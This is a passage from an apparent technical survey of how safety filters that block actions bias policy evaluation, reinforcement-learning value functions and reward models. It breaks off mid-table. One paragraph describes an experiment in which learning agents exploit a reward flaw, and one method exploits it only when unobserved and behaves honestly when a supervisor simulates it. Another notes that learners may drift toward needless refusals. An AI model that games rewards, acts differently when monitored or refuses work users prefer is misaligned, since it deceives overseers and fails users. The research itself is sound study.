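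Dudík and colleagues describe the method informally: "if there is data available, a correction is applied". A blocked action has no data, so its correction never happens and the regression's prediction stands. Sachdeva and colleagues show this by splitting the formula into supported and unsupported actions. With correct propensities, the bias is

average over x of [ Σ_{a: π₀(a | x) = 0} π(a | x) · (r̂(x, a) − r(x, a)) ]

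For A with the additive regression, that is 0.1 × (1.1 − q). The regression fits the recorded groups perfectly, so the corrections average zero and the doubly robust estimate is 0.80, the same as the direct method's. The propensities in the example are exactly right, which would normally guarantee an unbiased estimate however bad the regression is. But for blocked actions the estimate depends on the regression being correct, and nobody can check the regression on those actions.

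Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, prove that if contexts vary continuously and the regression can't be relied on, no method can improve on IPS or the doubly robust estimator by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But they assume overlap, so their result doesn't apply when the new policy would take actions that the filter always blocks.

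Tamano tries to restore the protection by using earlier contexts. The weights depend on how often an action follows an earlier context, such as a user's previous request, rather than the current one. A user whose previous request was routine may now send a routine or a sensitive request, so answers still follow that earlier context even if the filter blocks every answer to a sensitive request. In simulations, this almost eliminated the bias over most of the range. The method requires that, for a given earlier context and action, the regression's error doesn't depend on the current context. In this example, the regression would have to be equally wrong about answers to routine and sensitive requests from users with the same history. By default, the simulations left out the interaction that would break this condition. The condition is hard to defend with a safety filter, because the reason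 for having the filter is that answers to sensitive requests are assumed to be different.

### Why clipping the weights does not help

Analysts often stabilize estimates by *clipping*, or capping every importance weight at some maximum. This limits the influence of a few records with enormous weights but adds some bias. As Sachdeva and colleagues stress, missing support causes bias rather than excessive variance, so clipping doesn't fix it. A's largest weight is 1.11, so a cap of 10 would leave the estimate at 0.69.

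Suppose again that one sensitive request in a thousand gets an answer at random, and let q be 0.5. Each of these answers would get a weight of 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, and with 10,000 requests and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard error for A would be about 0.05. If the filter blocks every answer, the standard error falls to about 0.005. The estimate looks ten times as precise because the filter has removed the only records with any evidence about q.

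Clipping can affect a rare action almost as much as blocking it. With a cap of 10, the rare answers would contribute 0.2 × 0.001 × 10 × q = 0.002q instead of 0.1q, a 98% reduction. The average weight would fall to about 0.9, and the estimate would again depend on where the reward scale's zero is set. Swaminathan and Joachims note that clipping makes this dependence worse.

Some learning methods penalise policies whose estimates have a high variance, but this does not protect against missing support. A policy that took only blocked actions would have a weight of zero on every record, so its IPS estimate and the estimated variance would both be exactly 0.

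### Choosing a policy by its estimate

The bias does more damage when an algorithm searches many policies for the one with the highest estimate, because the search can favor policies whose values are overestimated. On the scale from 0 to 1, IPS gives C 0.64, A 0.69 and B 0.74, so the algorithm picks B. If q is really 1, C is worth 0.84, which is 0.1 more than B. On the scale from −1 to 0, the estimates after shifting back are 0.84 for C, 0.79 for A and 0.74 for B, so the algorithm picks C. If q is really 0, C is worth only 0.64, which is 0.1 less than B. The second mistake is more worrying for a safety filter, because the algorithm has learned to propose actions that the filter blocks.

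Theorem 1 of Sachdeva and colleagues gives a figure for how bad this can get. For a set of policies that includes the logging policy, there are rewards for which an algorithm with unlimited data can still choose a policy that falls short of the best one by at least

(r_max − r_min) · (largest unsupported share of any policy in the set)

where r_max and r_min are the ends of the reward scale. With A, B, C and the logging policy to choose from, the largest share is C's 0.2, so the loss can reach 0.2.

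The proof uses a case in which every recorded action earns r_min and every blocked action earns r_max. The policy with the largest unsupported share, D, then earns r_min + (r_max − r_min) · D, and the best policy earns at least as much. But IPS omits the blocked actions, so no policy gets an estimate above r_min. The logging policy's estimate is r_min, so the algorithm may choose it, even though it earns at least (r_max − r_min) · D less than the best policy. One policy with a large unsupported share is enough to create this risk for the whole set of policies.

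As printed, the proof works only if r_min is not negative. On a scale from −1 to 0, the opposite rewards produce the same loss. If every recorded action earns 0 and every blocked action −1, all policies get an estimate of 0, and the algorithm may choose the one that relies most on blocked actions. In the paper's own example of this, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but 60% of the bad policy's choices are unsupported. If each of those would earn −1, IPS leaves out −0.6 and gives both policies the same estimate. On a scale from −1 to 1, the theorem can overstate the loss. If the only options are the logging policy and one alternative, the IPS estimate of the alternative is off by at most the share of its choices that are unsupported, so a wrong choice can't lose more than that, which is half of the theorem's figure.

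Small logs can cause a similar failure without any filter. Swaminathan and Joachims describe a task in which each input has one right output among k, and the logging policy picks outputs at random. Suppose k = 100 and the loss is 0 for the right output and 1 for any other. A small log lacks most combinations of input and output, and a policy that picks only missing combinations gets an estimated loss of 0, the same as a perfect policy. If the losses are −2 and −1 instead, minimising the estimated loss favours policies that pick the logged outputs. Provided no input occurs twice, a policy that repeats the logged outputs gets an estimated loss of −100 or lower, though no policy's true loss can be below −2. Swaminathan and Joachims call this *propensity overfitting*. It fades as the log grows and includes more of the missing combinations, but a log never includes the outcomes of actions that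 a filter always blocks.

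## How blocked actions bias value functions in reinforcement learning

In the running example, each request is independent, so a wrong guess about a blocked answer affects only that answer's estimated value. A robot, or an assistant in a long conversation, makes many decisions in a row, each of which changes the situation for the next. Reinforcement learning handles this with a *value function*, a learned estimate of future reward from a state, or from an action taken in a state. The estimate for one state depends on the estimates for the states after it, so a wrong guess about a blocked action spreads to earlier states, including states where the filter never intervenes.

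### How a wrong guess travels backwards

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. When action a earns reward r and leads to state s′, the program makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The step size α controls how far the estimate moves, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The bracket contains the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Updating one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*.

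The maximum covers all actions in s′, including those never tried. Suppose s′ offers a safe action worth 1 and a blocked action whose value is estimated at 1.5. With a discount of 0.9 and no reward on the way, the previous state gets a value of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 instead of 0.9. The state before that gets 1.215 instead of 0.81, and ten steps before s′ the error is still 0.17.

This can reduce reward even if nothing unsafe ever happens. Suppose the previous state also has an exit worth 1. The program compares 1 with 1.35 and moves toward the blocked action. The filter then replaces that action with the safe one, and the system gets 0.9 instead of 1.

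Without a filter, overestimates tend to correct themselves, because a system that overrates an action will try it, earn less than expected and lower the estimate. A filter that always blocks the action prevents this correction. Taking the maximum over estimated values also favors overestimates. Suppose a state has ten blocked actions, all really worth 0.8, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten will average about 1.57.

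A neural network can worsen this bias because its estimate for a blocked action moves with its estimates for similar actions. Suppose a safe action earns 0.1 and returns the system to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, its true value is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. If the network always rates the blocked action 10% above the safe one, the safe action's estimated value settles at 10, the solution to Q = 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 × Q. If it rates the blocked action 20% higher, the multiplier on Q becomes 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and the estimate grows without limit.

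Blocking an action also removes from the data the states that only this action leads to, along with everything the system could have done there. In the one-step setting, by contrast, the filter didn't affect which requests came in. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) describes this problem for teams of robots that share a space. A filter that prevents collisions also keeps near-collision states out of the data, which then contain no examples of how to recover from them. Even rare blocked actions add up over many steps. If a policy picks a blocked action in 1% of its steps, 63% of its runs will have taken at least one action that the data don't cover within 100 steps.

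### Two ways to credit a blocked proposal

When the filter replaces a proposal, the learning program can attach the resulting reward to the proposal or to the action that ran.

Crediting the reward to the proposed action treats the filter as part of the environment. In the earlier speed-limit example, the filter changes proposals of 60 and 70 to 50, so both earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. The values are correct as long as the filter stays in place, since proposing 70 then earns as much as proposing 50. But training doesn't push the policy toward 50, and it may settle on proposals that would be dangerous without the filter.

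The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues report that this often worked better than a constant penalty or none in earlier experiments, including some with real quadrotors. However, a penalty also steers the policy away from good actions that the filter blocks by mistake.

Another option is to build the filter into the policy and compute how the executed action changes with the proposed one. If the policy proposes a speed of 60 and the filter caps it at 50, a small change in the proposal leaves the executed speed at 50, so the derivative is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the policy. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing was more harmful in this design than when the filter was treated as part of the environment. With a suitable extra term in the training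 objective, however, the built-in filter could match or outperform the alternative. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, both designs have the same best achievable values, so the choice between them only affects how well training works in practice.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* proves that a value function trained on executed actions estimates the value of the filtered policy, while one trained only on proposed actions generally doesn't match what the environment did. This result is compatible with crediting the proposed action, because a value function trained on proposals correctly estimates the result of *proposing* to drive at 70 while the filter is on, even though it misestimates the result of actually driving at 70.

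If the program credits only executed actions, a blocked action keeps its initial value. This is harmless if the log records which actions were allowed and the program takes the maximum over only those. The table shows the earlier example under several rules, assuming that the filter replaces a blocked action with the safe one.

| Rule | Value of the blocked proposal | Value of the previous state |
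|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposal with the fallback's reward | 1 | 0.9 |
| The same, minus a penalty of 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Credit executed actions, maximum over all actions | 1.5 (the initial guess) | 1.35 |
| Credit executed actions, maximum over allowed actions | 1.5, but unused | 0.9 |
| Credit the proposal with −1 and end the episode | −1 | 0.9 |

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use the rule in the last row. Whenever the filter intervenes, their algorithm SAILR records a reward of −1, treats the episode as over, and ignores what the backup policy did afterwards. Ordinary rewards in their setting are never negative, so the policy learns to avoid interventions. If training succeeds, the policy can run without the filter and be nearly as safe as the backup policy.

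### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general model for systems whose actions don't always run as chosen. A *modified-action Markov decision process* consists of the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount, plus a function

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a runs in state s when the system's policy is π

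For a hard filter, P_A is zero for every blocked action. P_A can also depend on the whole policy, so the model covers the case where a supervisor inspects a policy before letting it act.

The common learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary decision process, but they lead to different policies when something modifies the actions. Two rows of the table concern Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but updates from the value of one particular next action instead of the highest value among the next actions.

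| Objective | Example | Response to the modification |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total reward observed | Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and keep what works | Adapts fully |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Ignores it |
| Virtual policy value | Sarsa, with the next action drawn from the policy | Ignores it |
| Empirical policy value | Sarsa, with the next action that actually ran | Allows for later modifications but not the current one |

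Q-learning's update uses the executed action, its reward, the next state and a maximum over all actions, but not P_A, so its solution is the best policy for the environment without a filter. The last objective in the table sometimes has no solution.

An experiment in the paper shows that adapting to a filter can be undesirable. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and whether to complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

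Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and were caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to exploit the flaw in reality but not in simulation. Each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here despite their low rewards, because they make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

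The proofs that these algorithms reach their solutions have a condition that a hard filter breaks. Every action must run in every state infinitely often, and only executed actions count. Langlois and Everitt warn that a policy which explores at random may not achieve this, since the modification comes after the policy's choice. Under a hard filter a blocked action never runs, so the theorem that Q-learning learns the values of the unfiltered environment does not apply. (The supervisor in the experiment was no hard filter, because the real exploit went through whenever the simulated behavior was honest.)

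The blocked action keeps its initial value forever. If the remaining actions run often enough, their values converge to those of an imaginary environment in which the blocked action gives a reward equal to that initial value and ends the episode. SAILR deliberately sets this reward to −1. In plain Q-learning, it is whatever initial value the programmer chose. If that value is zero, the learned policy avoids the blocked action when rewards are positive and favors it when they are negative. How inverse propensity scoring treats blocked actions similarly depends on where zero falls on the reward scale.

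### When filtering does no harm

If a policy will always run behind the filter it trained with, we don't need to know what the blocked actions would have done. In the running example, policy A declines every sensitive request when it runs behind the filter, so it earns the same as policy B for any value of q.

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Given a set of failure states that must never occur, they call an action safe if the system can still avoid those states forever afterwards. A *perfect*, or least restrictive, filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded, that training starts in states from which failure is avoidable, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes.

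Under these conditions, no failure occurs during training. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes also converges with the filter in place. A policy within ε of the best in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy when it runs through the same filter.

A perfect filter never changes the actions of the best safe policy, so that policy gets the same return with the filter as without it. No policy can get a higher return in the filtered environment, because the actions that run are always safe, whatever the policy proposes.

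The theorem also resolves the missing-data problem. Because the program credits each proposal with whatever followed, it can try every proposal, and all of them are supported in the filtered environment. The policy needs no information about the filter.

The experiments support the theorem. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark: reaching a goal among pillars, and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback maneuver and checked that the car could still stop safely. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task. A second filter, which used a learned safety score, let some violations through, but fewer than two methods without a filter: soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used learning algorithm, and constrained policy optimization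 (CPO), which tries to keep average violations below a set limit.

Filtering for safety did not reduce the reward. On the goal task, both filtered versions matched SAC, while CPO needed far more training to catch up. On the circle task, the policy trained with the simulating filter learned faster and earned clearly more reward than all the others, probably because it spent no time driving into the wall. Neither filter was quite the perfect one the theorem assumes, so the result seems to hold even when the filter is somewhat imperfect. But the fallback policies and the safety score came from earlier training in a simulator, where the outcomes of unsafe actions could be collected without real crashes.

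*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to games between two robots that both take only safe actions. In a simulated touchdown game for four-legged robots, their policy, trained and run with the same filter, won 76.5% of its matches, compared with 56.0% for the best policy trained without a filter. It is still an open question what can be guaranteed when filters are imperfect.

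### An overcautious filter

Real filters also block actions that would have been harmless. If the filter leaves everything it allows unchanged, the same argument shows that training can reach the best policy among those the filter allows. The best safe policy may be much better, but the filtered data won't show whether it is.

For SAILR, Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. With rewards between 0 and 1, the learned policy falls short of the best safe policy by at most

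(2 / (1 − γ)) · P + ε

where P is the probability that the best policy would trigger the filter, averaged over time with the discount, and ε is the error left over from training. The largest possible return is 1 / (1 − γ), so apart from ε the loss is at most 2P of that maximum. If the best policy would trigger the filter with a probability of 5%, the loss could be 10% of the maximum. At 50% or more, the limit tells us nothing. An operator can't normally calculate P, because that requires knowing the best policy, but the formula does show why the filter's mistakes matter most where good policies need to go.

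### A filter that changes or disappears

The theorem of Oh and colleagues does not cover a policy that later runs without its filter, and such a policy can perform very badly. Gadipudi and colleagues trained robots using SAC with a filter, then removed it, and the robots collided in 98% of episodes. During training, an unsafe proposal had received the same reward as the safe action that replaced it, so the policy did not have to learn to tell them apart.

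Adding a filter only after training causes the opposite problem. Wu and colleagues took policies trained by four other methods and added the filter just for the matches. In the symmetric version of the game, this raised the share of matches without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. The policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them. The filter did more harm in the version with an attacker and a defender, where the strongest of these policies went from winning 68.1% of its matches to 46.0% and became no safer.

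A value function trained on proposed actions is valid only for the version of the filter used in training. Suppose the filter reduces any speed above 50 to 50, and the limit rises to 65 after training. The value function's estimate for proposing 60 describes driving at 50, but the vehicle will now drive at 60, for which there are no data. A value function trained on executed actions also lacks data above 50, but that gap is visible in the dataset, and its data for speeds up to 50 are still correct.

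### A weak learning signal

Oh and colleagues' theorem shows what training can eventually reach, but they leave the speed of learning to future work. Cao and colleagues argue that a hard fallback can slow learning badly. When the fallback takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the program gets little information about how to change the policy to avoid the next intervention. The abrupt switch near the safety boundary also makes values harder to estimate.

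They tested this with a cart that balances a pole. The fallback always steered the cart to the center of the track, while the task's target position was the center, 10 cm away or 20 cm away. With a hard filter and an off-center target, the number of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the error of the value function rose sharply at the same time. The fallback conflicted much less with the task in the circle task of Oh and colleagues, where the filter made learning faster. The circle lies inside the wall, so a car that follows it well rarely needs the filter. Whether a filter helps or hinders learning seems to depend on how much the fallback conflicts with the task.

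The remedy that Cao and colleagues propose, AutoSafe, blends the two actions instead of switching between them:

executed action = (1 − λ) · proposed action + λ · safe action

The fallback action's weight λ is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at the boundary. Changing the proposed action therefore changes the action that runs, except at the boundary, and the policy can learn from that. Replacing a hard fallback with blending raised the average return from 384.5 to 477.7 on the cart and from 17.5 to 740.8 on a simulated quadrotor. On a blood-sugar task, the hard fallback did slightly better, with −124.0 against −131.2. AutoSafe had no violations on any of the four simulated tasks. The quadrotor gain is large, but a hard filter that switches too early also keeps the system away from useful states, and this comparison doesn't separate that effect from the filter's weak learning signal.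 Blending also requires actions that can be averaged, and there is no obvious way to average an answer and a refusal.

### Pessimism in offline learning

*Offline* reinforcement learning works from a fixed log and can't try new actions, so it overrates untried ones even without a filter. Since about 2019, the main remedy has been *pessimism*, which means treating an action as bad until enough data shows otherwise.

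Early methods kept the learned policy close to the logging policy. In the example with a safe action worth 1 and a blocked one guessed at 1.5, this excludes the blocked action because the logging policy never ran it, and the previous state gets the correct value, 0.9. Other methods lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. A typical penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the log. If the penalty is 0.1 for an action with 100 records, it is 0.5 for one with 4, and an action with no records gets the lowest possible value.

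A rule that allows any action with a high enough propensity can still fail in a small log because of propensity overfitting. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) gives an example in which no policy can average more than 0, but a policy that avoids the logged actions wherever they earned 0 or less gets an estimated value of 1. Liu and colleagues therefore allow only actions that the log contains for similar states. This gave better policies than earlier methods in a medical simulator and on hospital records of sepsis patients.

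More recent methods avoid evaluating unlogged actions. *Implicit Q-learning*, from 2022, replaces the maximum over all actions with a value V(s) fitted only to logged ones. It minimises a squared error that gives weight τ to actions better than V(s) and 1 − τ to worse ones. Suppose the log contains two actions equally often, worth 1 and 0.4. The fit uses only these two values, not the guess of 1.5 for the blocked action. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is their mean, 0.7. With τ = 0.9 it is 0.94, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best logged action.

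Gadipudi and colleagues chose this method for their filtered data in November 2026. Most other offline methods evaluate actions drawn from the new policy, and those actions would have to be filtered jointly for all robots to match what would actually run. But pessimism doesn't supply the near-collision states missing from the data. To cover these without having any robot enter them, the researchers created artificial states in which robots were close to an obstacle or to each other, computed the filter's action in each one, and trained the policy to imitate those actions.

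The resulting policies ran without a filter. When each robot saw only its surroundings, teams had no collisions in the 1,800 test episodes, while a competing method had collisions in up to 44% of episodes. When robots saw the whole scene, the new method had collisions in up to 8.3% of episodes in the harder scenes. The approach requires a filter that works well in states it has rarely encountered and that remains available after data collection.

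The drawback of pessimism is that the learner always treats the filter's blocks as correct. In the running example, it would choose B even if answering sensitive requests were better.

### The survival instinct

Pessimism combined with filtered data can produce good behavior even when the rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, from logs in which they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The learned policies often hopped much better than the policy that produced the data, and in some cases better than a policy trained on the true rewards. They also fell less, though none of the false rewards encouraged staying upright.

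The explanation is in how the data came about. A recording stops when the robot falls, so longer recordings tend to come from better hopping. A pessimistic algorithm gives the lowest value to anything beyond the data and therefore prefers behavior that stays within the data for as long as possible. In effect it solves the problem

maximise the labelled reward, subject to never leaving the states and actions in the data

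The reward labels hardly matter if every policy that satisfies the constraint is good, a condition the paper calls *positive data bias*. The paper also proves that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the data, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will almost always stay in safe states.

Copying the logged actions one at a time doesn't have the same effect. In a small grid world with lava and a key, the recordings stopped whenever the agent touched lava. An agent that imitated the data failed because an action can be common in the log and still lead towards a place where the recordings end. The pessimistic agent looked further ahead and reached the key under all three false rewards.

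About 16,000 training runs with five algorithms show when the bias helps:

| Data | Result with false rewards |
|---|---|
| Recordings end at a failure, so longer ones are better | Often good, especially with the most pessimistic algorithms |
| An expert produced the data | Mostly good, because staying within the data means acting like the expert |
| Many different policies produced the data | Usually worse than with true rewards |
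| All recordings have the same length and quality varies | At best about as good as imitating the data |

A wider range of data, which researchers usually want, can do harm when the rewards are unreliable, because it gives the agent more ways to survive while performing badly.

The type of filter matters for the same reason. A filter that ends the episode creates the helpful link between an episode's length and its quality. If the filter instead replaces the action and lets the episode continue, that link is missing, so the learned policy may be safe but still needs correct rewards to perform well. Deleting unsafe steps afterwards can also work. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports a preliminary test on Safety Gymnasium data that removed every step with a safety cost and then ran ordinary offline algorithms. Except on the circle tasks, where other methods also struggled,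 the results were comparable to those of the best specialised safety algorithm, which used all the data and knew the cost limit. Deletion can backfire if it removes every recorded way of continuing from some state, because then no policy can stay within the data.

Li and colleagues warn that the bias can also work against what the user wants, and that even correct rewards may not help then. An assistant's filter could easily cause this. If it cuts off many careful answers halfway but lets every refusal finish, a pessimistic learner that treats the cutoff as the edge of the data will lean towards refusing, even where users rate the careful answers higher.

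To measure the bias, the paper proposes training on the three false rewards and comparing the worst of the resulting policies with the best achievable return:

estimated bias = J_best / (J_best − J_worst)

If the best return is 100 and the worst policy earns 90, the estimate is 10; if the worst policy earns 50, the estimate is 2. When the estimate is high, a good result on the same data is weak evidence that the reward labels were right. Computing the estimate requires running the three policies, which is easy in a simulator. On a real system, they would have to run behind the filter, and its corrections would make all three look better than they are.

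## How missing unsafe responses bias reward models

Because a language model's answers rarely come with a reward, developers usually ask raters, human or automated, to compare two responses to the same prompt. They then train a *reward model* to give the preferred response a higher score, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as the reward. If a safety filter removes unsafe responses before anyone compares them, the reward model will still score such responses, but its scores may be wrong because it had no comparisons of them to learn from.

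### What comparisons can identify

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. With r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y to another response y′ is

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

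The likelihood used to train a reward model on preferences depends only on differences between scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that adding any function of the prompt to all the scores leaves this likelihood unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Inverse propensity scoring, which counts blocked actions as zero, therefore gives them an arbitrary value.

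Even the difference between two responses' rewards is identifiable only if a chain of comparisons links them. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) cites this as a classical result. Suppose a team has two safe and two unsafe responses to a sensitive request, and raters compare responses only within each pair. The safe pair is a careful answer and a refusal, and the careful answer wins 73% of the time. The unsafe pair is a detailed answer and a vague one, and the detailed answer wins 88% of the time.

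| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 |
| Careful safe answer | 1 |
| Vague unsafe answer | c |
| Detailed unsafe answer | c + 2 |

Every value of c fits the data equally well. If c is 0, the detailed unsafe answer has the highest score, and if c is −5, it scores −3, well below the refusal. So raters must compare unsafe responses with safe ones, as well as with each other. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives a harmless example: if nobody compares a poem with a piece of code, a reward model's scores are no basis for ranking one above the other.

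A few comparisons between the groups make c identifiable but leave the estimate imprecise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses the *Fiedler value* to measure how well the comparisons connect the responses. This value depends on how often raters compare each pair, and it is zero if the responses fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them. Suppose raters also compare the careful answer with the vague unsafe one. If all three comparisons are equally common, the Fiedler value is 0.195. If only 1% of comparisons link the safe pair to the unsafe pair, it falls to 0.0099.

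### When every training response is harmless

Most preference datasets have only a couple of responses per prompt, so a reward model has to learn from features that responses to many prompts share. Suppose the score depends on two features:

score = detail + v × harm

Harm is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for any other. If the filter has removed all unsafe responses, harm is always 0 and the weight v has no effect on any comparison. Each training step changes v in proportion to the difference in harm between the two responses, which is always 0. The weight therefore keeps its initial value, as the value of a blocked action does in Q-learning, or shrinks to zero if training penalises large weights.

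The table compares an unsafe answer with a detail of 3 and a refusal with a detail of 0.

| v | Score of the unsafe answer | Score of the refusal | Predicted chance that the unsafe answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −6 | −3 | 0 | 5% |

All three versions fit the training data, and any held-out pairs from it, equally well. If v is 0, reinforcement learning would push the language model towards the unsafe answer, leaving only the filter to block it.

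A neural network scores an unsafe response based on what it has learned about similar responses, because it has no separate weight for harm. If raters mark down rude answers and the network represents rudeness and harm in similar ways, it will also mark down unsafe answers to some extent. But raters also tend to reward answers that do everything the user asked, which can raise the scores of unsafe answers too. Filtered data can't show which effect is larger.

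### Overlap between features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask when a reward model can generalise to texts no rater has seen. They treat the prompt and two responses like the drug in a medical study, with the rater's choice as the outcome. They then adapt the usual conditions of causal inference to this setting.

One condition is *consistency*, which requires the recorded choice to be the rater's choice between exactly the recorded texts. A dataset breaks this condition if it records the proposed response but the rater saw the filter's refusal instead.

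Another condition is overlap, also called positivity. For text, it would require every combination of a prompt and two responses to have some chance of appearing. No dataset can come close to covering these combinations, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible responses of just 20 tokens.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the condition to features instead of texts. They assume that a text affects preferences only through a limited set of features (*latent sufficiency*). These can be features of the prompt, such as its topic, of the response, such as its length, or of the two together, such as whether the response follows the instructions. *Latent positivity* requires every combination of these features to have some chance of appearing. If both conditions hold and nothing confounds the choices, the right prediction for a new pair is raters' average choice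 on pairs with the same features.

Harm is one of the features that influence raters' preferences. If a filter removes every unsafe response, the data contain no harmful responses, so latent positivity fails.

Many filters are narrower. Suppose one blocks unsafe answers about weapons but lets through unsafe answers about fraud. A reward model can then learn from the fraud examples how much raters dislike harm, and apply the same penalty to weapons. This works only if the penalty is similar for both topics. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that a response feature rarely has the same effect for every kind of prompt. For example, a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. But they acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so a model may generalise well without meeting them all.

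### Two experiments with correlated features

The paper's two experiments test reward models on features that rarely or never vary separately in the training data. This problem is related to the one a safety filter creates, but neither experiment involves a safety filter.

The first uses UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. The researchers defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label pairs of responses. They built training sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly the two features were correlated. The reward models saw only the texts and the labels. The researchers tested the models on new pairs of the same kind and, separately, on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

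| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rises, accuracy falls by 6.7 points on the shifted pairs but only 1.7 points on the similar ones, so an ordinary held-out test would miss most of the problem. The shifted pairs seem to be harder anyway, since accuracy on them is 4.8 points lower even with no correlation. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is closest to normal practice.

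Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical problem and not a failure of identification. If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution and the two features have a correlation of 0.9, about 14% of pairs still contain a response that scores higher on one feature and lower on the other, and a larger dataset would contain more such pairs. But a filter that removes every unsafe response leaves no pairs in which the more detailed response is less safe, however large the dataset.

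The second experiment comes closer to missing overlap. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other. The prompts differ between the parts, so the type of prompt indicates what the raters were judging. The researchers used an expanded version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of responses to prompts from the harmless part. They varied how often the training data paired each type of prompt with its usual objective.

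The experiment compared three reward models. The simplest received the objective as an extra input, another had a separate output for each objective, and the third added a penalty to stop its internal representation from revealing the prompt type. When prompt type fully determined the objective, as in the original dataset, all three scored just below 55% on unusual combinations of the two, where guessing would give 50%. When some training examples broke the pattern, all three improved, and the more elaborate designs did better than the simple one. A good design can therefore help when prompt types and objectives overlap only a little, but in this experiment it could not make up for a complete lack of overlap.

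Newer designs have the same limitation. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model's internal representation into one part meant to hold what causes preferences and another meant to hold irrelevant features such as length. Only the first part affects the score, and training penalises any information in it that doesn't help to predict preferences. The design improved accuracy on mathematics and dialogue and made scores less sensitive to length and flattery. But if all training responses are harmless, information about harm doesn't help to predict preferences, so the penalty would probably remove it.

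### Keeping only safe winners and unsafe losers

Some developers filter in the opposite direction and keep only pairs in which a safe response beat an unsafe one. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, did this with the public datasets PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge each response and kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs, or 11.8%. Their published percentages are enough to work out what kinds of pairs they discarded.

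| Pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe winner, unsafe loser (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
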